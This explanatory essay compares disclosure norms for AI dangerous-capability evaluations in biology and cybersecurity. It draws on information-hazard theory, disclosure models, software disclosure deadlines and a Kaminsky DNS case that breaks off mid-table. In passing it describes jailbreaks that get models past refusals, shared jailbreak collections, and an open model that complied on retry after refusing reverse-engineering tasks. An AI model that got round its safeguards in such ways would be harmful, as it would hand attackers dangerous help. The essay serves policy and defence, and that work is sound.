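# Why disclosure norms for biological and cyber AI evaluations diverge

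## What an AI evaluation can disclose, and to whom

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. The leading AI companies run these tests on their new models, as do some governments and specialist firms. Whoever runs the test then has to decide how much to disclose, and to whom.

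Software security and biology have different norms for what to disclose and to whom. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and publish once a fix exists, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Biologists who find a way to make a pathogen more dangerous often withhold the details, because nobody can send out a fix for a pathogen. AI evaluators have inherited both practices. They test the same model for biology and for hacking, and they often have to report on the two in the same document.

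### How the tests work and who runs them

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, described four main methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The simplest is a set of automatically scored questions, which is quick but shallow. When AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%, but this doesn't show what a person could do with the answers. In red-teaming, experts probe a model for harmful abilities and try to get around its safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop a public model from giving dangerous help. Human uplift studies compare the help people get from a model with the help they get from existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal and let it work with little supervision.

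Many hacking tests are agent evaluations inside a cyber range. AISI builds its ranges as simulated networks of machines with a chain of flaws, which the model must follow from a first foothold to a target. The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no route planted by the designers. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

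Developers run many tests in-house. Government evaluators include Britain's AISI and a division of the US Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls that division by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); in May 2026 it was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent evaluators include the security firm Irregular, which published its own verdict on an OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Outside evaluators depend on what the developer lets them see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that they often get limited access, little information and little time, and propose three levels to describe the differences. At the lowest, the evaluator can send prompts and read replies but knows very little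 about the model. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect the model's inner workings and has comprehensive information about it.

Results usually reach the public in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency among these documents. Many don't explain how the testers ran an evaluation, or how its results led to a judgment about danger.

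### The parts of a report

A full evaluation report has about eight parts. The table below fills them in for two invented tests. The biology test uses baker's yeast in place of anything dangerous, and the hacking test targets the simulated network of a fictional dairy.

| Part | Invented biology test | Invented hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A beginner with a small budget wants to grow yeast at home | A criminal gang wants to lock the dairy's files and demand a ransom |
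| Tasks | 50 questions about failed yeast cultures, with an answer key | Get from a visitor's laptop to the billing server |
| Method | Two biologists grade every answer | 20 attempts, each with the same time limit |
| Model settings | Named version; refusals on in one run, off in another | Named version; refusals off |
| Score | 41 of 50 (beginners with a search engine: 22) | 14 of 20 attempts succeed |
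| Transcripts | The model's complete advice | Every command the model typed |
| Specific weaknesses found | A wording that gets the model past its refusals | A flaw in a real login program that the testers had installed in the simulation |
| Verdict on risk | The model gives beginners substantial help | The model can attack weakly defended networks alone |

The yeast report could be published in full without harming anyone. If the report covered a dangerous pathogen instead, only some of its rows would be harmless. The rest would pose what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), called an information hazard. He defined this as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or let someone cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea that a skilled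 reader can develop without further help.

An attention hazard arises when a report points would-be attackers to a promising idea, even if the report gives no details and the idea is already in print. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search a vast number of ways to do harm for the best one, so defenders who publicly worry about one method shorten the search. He catalogued information hazards but deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling something an information hazard therefore means that publishing it could do harm, which the benefits may still outweigh.

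Transcripts carry the most obvious hazard. If a model has correctly explained how to work with a dangerous organism, anyone who reads the transcript gets that explanation without needing the model. Tasks raise the same problem when they are published with an answer key. McCaslin and colleagues show how an evaluator can still publish a sample. In their mock example, they black out the pathogen, the genetic change and about 600 words of procedure. Readers can still see the form of the question, its difficulty compared with the rest of the test, and roughly how much technical detail a good answer needed.

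The main worry about disclosing a threat scenario is the attention it could draw. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the abilities that would matter. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposes sharing fully specified scenarios only within trusted networks. These positions are closer than they sound, because a report can describe a possible attacker without giving a worked-out plan.

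Readers can't learn any biology from an evaluation score, but the score can mislead them, so Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to give a range with almost every score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere from 74 to 89.

Model settings are mostly harmless to disclose too, and readers can badly misjudge a result without them. AISI tested Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result measures what the models can do. A member of the public using the normal product might get much less. Conversely, a developer who reports only results with safeguards on makes the model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way round them. Even the model's name is sensitive in one case, when the model is both good at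 producing harmful information and poorly guarded. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing attention to such a model.

Deciding how much to disclose about testing methods is harder. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, because a low score after a weak attempt proves little. But the techniques testers use can also help someone who wants to misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum consulted experts on whether to publish these techniques and found no consensus. Many favoured publication, but not enough for the Forum to recommend it.

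Attackers can most directly use the specific weaknesses that an evaluation finds. ISED compares publishing a misuse test in full to handing the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". The evaluation's overall verdict reveals much less. For example, Irregular concluded that attackers who used GPT-6 Astra could be a real danger to working systems, although it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Attackers learn from this that the model may be worth trying, but so do the people who defend those systems, and they can make more use of the information.

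### Who can receive it

Each part of a report can go to the public, to approved researchers, to the model's developer, to governments, or to nobody. ISED recommends a similar split, in which the public gets enough to understand the result, and trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers can see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including weaknesses, to improve the model.

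Even an audience that should receive sensitive findings may need to be denied other details. The developer, for example, needs to know the wording that defeats its safeguards, but there are good reasons to keep the question set from it. Once test questions enter the training data of later models, a high score may show only that the model has seen the questions before. ISED therefore advises evaluators to hold some questions back, but thinks this would reduce the problem much only if they held back a large share. In 2024, AISI also said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the results. This kind of secrecy protects the test, so it makes sense even when the subject is harmless.

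Developers also exchange findings with one another. The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that by February 2026 they had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In a later brief, the Forum adds that a developer may voluntarily tell a government agency about a model's new ability or early red-teaming findings.

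Sometimes government is the only audience outside the company. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which then housed the American centre under its old name, CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A month later Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The rules for testing have also been withheld. The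 White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

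AISI published its Zero Energy result with an accompanying paper. Both governments test advanced models for hacking ability, but one tells the public far more than the other, so who receives the information cannot depend only on how dangerous it is.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report but give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Readers still have to trust that party, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

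The remaining option is to tell nobody, which also carries a risk. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### Three kinds of finding

The right audience also depends on what the evaluation finds, which can be a flaw in someone's system, a weakness in the model's safeguards, or a general ability of the model. Unlike general abilities, system flaws and safeguard weaknesses can be patched, meaning that someone can fix the problem and deliver the fix to users.

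The faulty login program in the dairy test is a flaw in someone's system, which security researchers call a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the defender has had no time to prepare a fix. The flaw existed before anyone tested the model, and the program's maker can repair it. Once users have installed the repair, the details are much less useful to an attacker. Systems used in biology can have flaws too, such as gaps in the software that synthetic DNA companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

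A prompt that gets past a model's refusals exposes a weakness in the safeguards, which the developer is responsible for fixing. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a new filter protects every user's session at once. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that evaluators may share such a weakness more widely after it is fixed, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This arrangement does not work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall or update every copy. The technology news site The Decoder notes that monitoring, filters and user limits all depend on controlling access to the model. It also describes an open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, that sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks but complied when testers tried again.

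A general ability does not come from a single fault, because a model that can coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work uses the same knowledge that makes it useful to a student. The developer can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or decline to release it, but these measures limit access to the ability without removing it. Other developers' models also tend to catch up. The Decoder reports that open-weight models now match the hacking ability that the best closed models had four months earlier; in AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

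AI companies already draw part of this distinction. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's summary of the 2025 agreement, lists jailbreaks under "vulnerabilities" and biological, cyber and autonomous abilities under "capabilities of concern". The agreement covers only matters unique to frontier AI, so it excludes flaws in other people's software.

Of the three kinds of finding, a biology test mostly produces a measurement of ability, sometimes with a jailbreak. A hacking test can produce both of these and also reveal flaws in real systems, and at the highest level of danger it can hardly avoid revealing them. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other criteria, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Testers who confirm that a model meets this definition have measured a general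 ability, which no one can patch. They also have working attacks on real systems, and the people who maintain those systems need to hear about them before anyone else.

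## Why publishing a danger can help defenders in one field and attackers in another

When OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. The company described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students rebuilt the model and published their copy. One of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying by several.

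Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software security would carry over to AI research, because defenders of software have advantages that defenders elsewhere lack. To compare fields, they listed the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. These factors apply equally to a report on a software flaw, a virus or a model's abilities. The two authors considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worthwhile overall.

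### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is likely for software flaws, since there is a constant supply of them and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. They reject the argument that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same result, since every group in the field could use that excuse. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

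Attackers who do learn something new still have to use it. Some would never read or understand a scientific paper, and others would understand it but lack the money, equipment or hands-on skill to act on it. How much they need depends on the finding. A single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software, but Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge. Publications meant for defenders can also help attackers, since a paper that explains how a detector works may show readers how to avoid it.

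Publication therefore most helps attackers of middling ability, who can use a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If someone publishes a new way to open a common safe, a master safecracker might already know it, and a clumsy amateur could not carry it out. A burglar who has the tools and skill but would never have thought of the method gains the most.

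The width of this zone depends on the finding. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone able to use it gains from its publication. If a researcher publishes a finished exploit, people with very little skill gain as well. Different parts of one publication also help different attackers. The central idea is most useful to skilled people who had nearly found it themselves, while ready-made code helps people who could not have written their own. In an AI evaluation report, a transcript with complete instructions would help a beginner, and a technique for getting past safeguards would help someone who already knows what to ask for.

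AI models probably change both who can use published information and who needs it. Someone who can't follow a technical paper can ask a model to explain it, so more people can use what others publish. But an attacker whose model is good at finding software flaws has less need of publications, so keeping those flaws secret is less useful.

Lewis and colleagues add that the number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Defenders who expect a few highly capable enemies can discuss easily discovered dangers fairly freely, because those enemies probably know about them already. If defenders expect many unskilled attackers, publicising even an obvious insight is risky, since most of those attackers would never have reached it alone. Dangerous projects also tend to need several pieces of knowledge, so publishing one does less harm while many others remain unknown. The worst piece to publish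 is the one that is hardest to find, which may be a practical laboratory technique rather than an experimental result.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know about a danger before it is published. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but valuable if it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses. Once defenders know of a weakness, a fix has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost.

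Software often meets these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many computers install it automatically, and a website's owner can protect every visitor at once. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with mechanical locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Blaze acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths, whose trade was more secretive, called Blaze irresponsible.

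Publication helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons. The design of a uranium centrifuge would help a state make a bomb but would not help anyone build a better shelter. Some viruses pose a similar problem, because scientists may know a great deal about a virus and still fail to make a vaccine, as they had with HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

People can also use AI to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals telephoned a company using an artificial imitation of its chief executive's voice. The fraud depended on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that they cannot quickly change. Software that detects fake voices would help only if companies were willing to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. For reasons like these, the two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a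 significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion fits fraud and propaganda better than hacking, because AI hacking targets digital systems, which they consider the easiest kind to repair at scale.

### How many tries an attacker gets

Peter Swire, a legal scholar, had proposed a simpler model in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* recounts, Swire began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's answer was that either can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, each with an example here:

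| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: an ordinary street map | Open source: program code that many outsiders can check |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning about a new fraud, passed between banks |

Soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy largely because their enemies get different numbers of tries. A hidden minefield works best against the first people to cross it, but someone attacking a program can fail, learn something and easily try again. Swire (2004), *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, explains that computer security often involves many attacks by people who learn from each one and talk to one another. Secrecy therefore tends not to protect a firewall or a popular program for long.

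Swire had posted the paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list of security researchers, and some of them disagreed. Aitel (2004), *Security & Obscurity*, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker lacks continuous access. The same difference now separates hosted AI models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and attack repeatedly in private.

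Shostack (2004) argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low will rely on secrets that have already leaked. Attackers may also need only enough information to get started. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard, and added that there is less reason to keep quiet if attackers already have enough information.

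Repeated attempts are harder in biology than in software, because testing an altered organism takes equipment, time and skill, and a failed attempt may expose the person who makes it. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy should therefore work better in biology. It should also work better when defenders are easy to identify and act on orders than when they are numerous strangers whom nobody can reach without telling everyone.

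### A small model of the trade-off

In *Crypto-Gram*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2000) used the term "window of exposure" for the period before the maker of a product has written a patch and users have installed it. A later issue, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), described a graph of danger against time, in which the area under the curve is the total danger. Supporters of secrecy and supporters of full disclosure both want to make that area as small as possible. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail at once, whether or not a patch exists.

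The illustration below simplifies the area to a rectangle. The expected number of attacks equals the attack rate multiplied by the exposure time, which is the average time a target stays open to an attack after someone finds the weakness. Publishing reduces the number of attacks when

(rate after publishing) × (exposure after publishing) < (rate before) × (exposure before),

where "before" means what would happen if the finder kept quiet. All the numbers are invented.

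| Choice | Attacks per year | Exposure (years) | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Publish, and a fix arrives quickly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Publish, and the fix takes longer | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Publish, and no fix exists | 2 | 5 | 10 |

In this example, publishing makes attacks 20 times as frequent. A quick fix cuts exposure by a factor of 25, so publishing still reduces the expected number of attacks. Publishing breaks even if exposure lasts three months and doubles the expected attacks if it lasts six. If no fix exists, exposure does not fall, so the higher frequency means more attacks unless every attacker already knew about the danger. Publishing might still help in another way, for example by persuading people to stop using the product.

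Exposure is averaged across users, so a few slow ones can raise it a lot. Suppose nine in ten users install a patch 0.1 years (about five weeks) after publication, and the rest take four years. Average exposure is then 0.49 years, so publishing increases attacks even though most users patched quickly.

In this model, coordinated disclosure leads to fewer expected attacks than immediate publication. Suppose the maker takes 0.25 years to prepare a patch in secret, while attacks stay at 0.1 a year. After publication, attacks rise to 2 a year for the 0.1 years users take to install the patch. The expected number of attacks is 0.1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.225, a little over half the number expected from immediate publication with a quick fix. This advantage disappears if the maker feels no public pressure and never writes the patch.

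Severity multiplies the damage that publishing prevents and the damage it enables equally, so it does not affect whether publishing reduces expected damage overall. It does affect the size of the change, which is a thousand times larger for an attack that would cost £1 billion than for one that would cost £1 million. Severity can still influence the wider decision because the benefits to science do not grow with the damage an attack would do, so a severe danger can outweigh them where a mild one would not.

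Uncertainty about the fix can also change whether publishing helps defenders. If there is an 80% chance that exposure will be 0.2 years and a 20% chance that it will be 0.5, the average is 0.26 years, just past the break-even point. Publishing would then probably reduce attacks, but it would increase the expected number. Lewis and colleagues also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

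Some institutions sort findings mainly by how bad misuse would be. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the research organisation RAND developed for its own biosecurity work. Reviewers score a project's probability and impact on five-point scales, which place it in one of four categories. Low-risk projects go ahead freely, higher-risk ones may have to withhold methods or data, and RAND may halt the most dangerous. Researchers can use such scores to judge how careful to be, but when someone can fix a severe flaw, a careful researcher would also tell that person quickly.

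There is some evidence on this trade-off in real software. For their 2015 study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. They reported on LSE's business blog that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner, and that the total was about the same. In the terms of the model, a higher rate and a shorter exposure cancelled out. Ransbotham and Mitra did not compare either kind of disclosure with permanent secrecy, but their result suggests that immediate publication has no automatic advantage over limited disclosure, even in a field where fixes are relatively easy.

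In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) made a similar calculation for students on a biosecurity course. They imagined a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. Publishing it today would extend the exposure from 20 years to 30, an increase of half. They concluded that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That figure is right only if the design alone carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it accounts for 5% of a total risk of, say, 4%, publishing adds 0.1 percentage points. Publishing raises the risk in both cases because the example includes no fix that could shorten the exposure.

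### Two professional cultures

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Jeff Kaufman argues that theculture of computer security has been very good for that field but would be bad for biosecurity. Computer security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they found a flaw so that others can find similar ones. They try to break any new system they meet, and when told they don't need to know something, they try to find out. A software company can repair its own product, but no company is responsible for repairing the human body, and in biology a specific fix can take years and a general one may be impossible.

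Kaufman explains the biologists' caution by imagining a world that has automated its cars and surgery without ever developing computer security. The original programmers have left, and nobody remembers how the code works. One determined person could cause immense destruction, but the people with the right skills prefer to do other things. Enthusiasts who published flaws in that world would help attackers long before anyone could repair the systems.

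Not all biologists share biosecurity specialists' views on disclosure, however. Kaufman notes that an older set of norms in biology favors even more openness than those of computer security, because it developed when the main threats were natural and publishing research could not help a natural virus. Biologists therefore also disagree among themselves over dangerous findings, as in the dispute that began in 2011 over bird flu experiments.

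Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to disclose hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. That might mean checking who gets access, or publishing a discovery without explaining how someone could misuse it. They also give examples of openness that backfired. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and started its own programme. Bakerlee and Alexanian quote a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

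Another reason for caution is that nobody can take back a published idea, while a researcher who keeps quiet today can still publish next year. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that 24 people may think of something dangerous and say nothing, but a 25th can still release it permanently. They advise people to consult others before acting alone. The scientists and officials who could act on a biological warning are often few and easy to identify, so a researcher can tell them first and still tell everyone later. But silence can also be hard to undo if people keep building systems around a weakness they haven't been told about.

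### The case against secrecy

In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, experts disagreed about whether current disclosure practice in biosecurity is too conservative or not cautious enough. One thought that people underestimate bad actors and need to talk about the threats, but without giving away recipes.

Critics often complain that outsiders cannot check claims about secret dangers. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish object that someone can end a discussion simply by calling something an "info hazard", since the reasons for secrecy may themselves be secret. Outsiders already struggle to judge AI's effect on biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the available research, found that studies were at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

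Supporters of secrecy can reply that an independent reviewer could inspect the hidden evidence and vouch for it, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for AI evaluations. Much of what outsiders need is also harmless to publish. Researchers can report how many people took part in a study and what help the comparison group had without helping anyone make a weapon, so the danger of the subject does not excuse vague reporting.

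Mistakes also last longer when few people can look for them. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin. Other laboratories eventually tested the toxin and found that existing antitoxins worked against it. The remedy is to let several competent laboratories test such a claim early, which can be done without telling the public, though the discoverers must give up control over who checks their work.

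The most serious objection to withholding information is that defenders may need it. In 2001 Australian scientists working to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the result to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later praised the paper for showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

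Lewis and colleagues think publication in such a case needs a stronger justification, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. A researcher could privately warn drug developers, who could start work without a public paper. Warning every team that might repeat the experiment by accident would have been much harder, because a private warning reaches only the people the discloser knows to contact, and nobody could have listed those teams.

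Bakerlee and Alexanian also reply that defenders often don't need the details. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines would protect people against a wide range of threats, including ones nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to fund such measures without publishing lists of new dangers. But the mousepox result exposed a weakness in a particular defence, and people who had planned to rely on it needed to know.

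Secrecy also works badly when it is imposed late, because a public argument about whether to release a paper draws attention to it. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to judge the hazard before they begin the work. AI evaluators are well placed to do this, since they usually choose in advance which dangerous abilities to test for.

### Does biology really have no patch?

Biology has some equivalents to a software patch. Vaccines and treatments protect people from many diseases, and DNA manufacturers can refuse suspicious orders. But publication reduces attacks only if the resulting fix shortens exposure by a larger factor than publication raises the attack rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a finding would raise the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1% a year, and that the danger would otherwise last 20 years. Publishing would then reduce the expected number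 of attacks only if a countermeasure protected people within two years.

Some countermeasures might be that quick. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the prospect of an effective treatment within a reasonable time could weigh in favour of publishing. But after scientists have developed and tested a vaccine, factories have to make enough doses, health services have to deliver them, and people have to accept them. The existence of a vaccine also doesn't show that everyone should read how a pathogen was altered, since its developers may need that information but people can receive the vaccine without it.

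Synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check their customers' orders, lowers the rate of attack by making a dangerous organism harder to obtain, but it does not protect people once someone has released the organism. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, judged that the screening system of the time did not cover most firms and could not reliably stop someone from assembling a potential pandemic pathogen. Esvelt proposed a cooperative international network that would screen encrypted orders, with boycotts by journals and funders to make firms take part.

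Much of this protection is software. If a researcher finds a gap in a screening program, the program's makers can write a patch and send it to every manufacturer that uses the program, however dangerous the biology involved. Coordinated disclosure can therefore work here, although customers of firms that never screen orders wouldn't need to exploit the gap.

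## Software flaws: from full disclosure to fixed deadlines

Before full disclosure became common, software companies could safely ignore people who reported flaws to them. Schneier described how this worked in a 2007 essay defending full disclosure. Researchers sent the details privately, and the companies did nothing, trusting that nobody else would find the flaw. Some threatened to sue if the researcher went public. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but gave no details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

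Schneier's economic explanation was that a flaw harms a program's users far more than it harms the company that sold it. The company therefore treats the flaw mainly as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem urgent.

Bugtraq, an open mailing list where researchers could publish software flaws, began on 5 November 1993. Until then, many had relied on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which issued vague advisories. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, the first archived Bugtraq message took its subject line from a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician thanked the sender for a clear post "without a bunch of legal noise". Supporters of the list argued that attackers already knew many of these flaws, and that system administrators needed the details to check their own machines. Opponents thought publishing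 the details helped attackers and amounted to extorting software companies.

Microsoft became the main target. In 1997 a programmer released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords, and the company denied that this was a security flaw. Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that in October 2001 the manager of Microsoft's security response centre was still calling the publication of flaws "information anarchy". By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for this change. Their history draws on interviews with participants, who may overestimate their own influence, but it fits Schneier's account of what made companies act.

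### The deadline as a compromise

In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Centre (CERT/CC) announced a new rule on the Bugtraq mailing list. The centre would tell the affected companies about a flaw and publish it 45 days later, whether or not they had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Some people thought even this was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor helped "the bad guys", who didn't need 45 days.

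A deadline gives the company time to write a patch without letting it put the work off forever. Schneier accepted the arrangement, but thought it worked only because researchers could still threaten full disclosure. If a company knew a researcher would never publish, it could go back to ignoring reports.

Google's experience supports this. Its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, the Google team that now looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, therefore gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the details. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. Without a patch,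 the team publishes the details on day 90, unless the vendor commits to delivering one within a further 14 days.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, but allows more discretion. The security firm VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as a public disclosure.

| Finder or coordinator | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Extra time |
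|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to be shorter | Longer if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 days for a promised patch (3 if attackers already use the flaw) |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

All three disclose sooner once attacks begin, because attackers already know about the flaw and secrecy only keeps it from their targets. CERT/CC gives early notice to trusted parties who can help with the solution, and sometimes to operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor early, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

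Project Zero publishes technical details even after a fix exists, partly so that other researchers can learn from them. It also thinks that withholding them would achieve little, since attackers can quickly work out what a patch repaired by comparing the old and new versions of the program, whereas defenders rarely have the resources for such detailed analysis.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that many fixes pass through several companies. For example, the maker of a graphics chip may repair its software before the phone companies that use the chip have passed the repair on. With early notice, those companies know to expect it. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers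 because it leaves out anything the team thinks would make the flaw much easier to find. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

In July 2026, the network equipment maker Cisco was finding so many flaws with AI that it began bundling the fixes into releases announced on a twice-monthly schedule. Cisco said on its blog that some flaws its own staff find will no longer get a separate notice, even if they are serious enough to have qualified for one before. Customers now have fewer notices to read but less information about why a particular update matters, and skilled attackers can still study the patches.

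### A secret patch and an early leak

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of machines. Attackers could use the flaw to plant false addresses, allowing them to send people to a fake bank website or intercept their email. The flaw was in the design of the system itself, so no single company could repair it (*The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, MIT Technology Review, 2008).

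Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most common DNS software, secretly gathered experts at Microsoft's campus. Some flew in without knowing what the problem was. The group chose a stopgap that would force an attacker to make billions of guesses instead of tens of thousands and would hide the exact nature of the flaw. CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors. The vendors had to release their patches together, because attackers could have used the first patch to work out how to attack other vendors' customers.

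| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | CERT/CC first hears of the flaw |
| 31 March | Experts meet at Microsoft |
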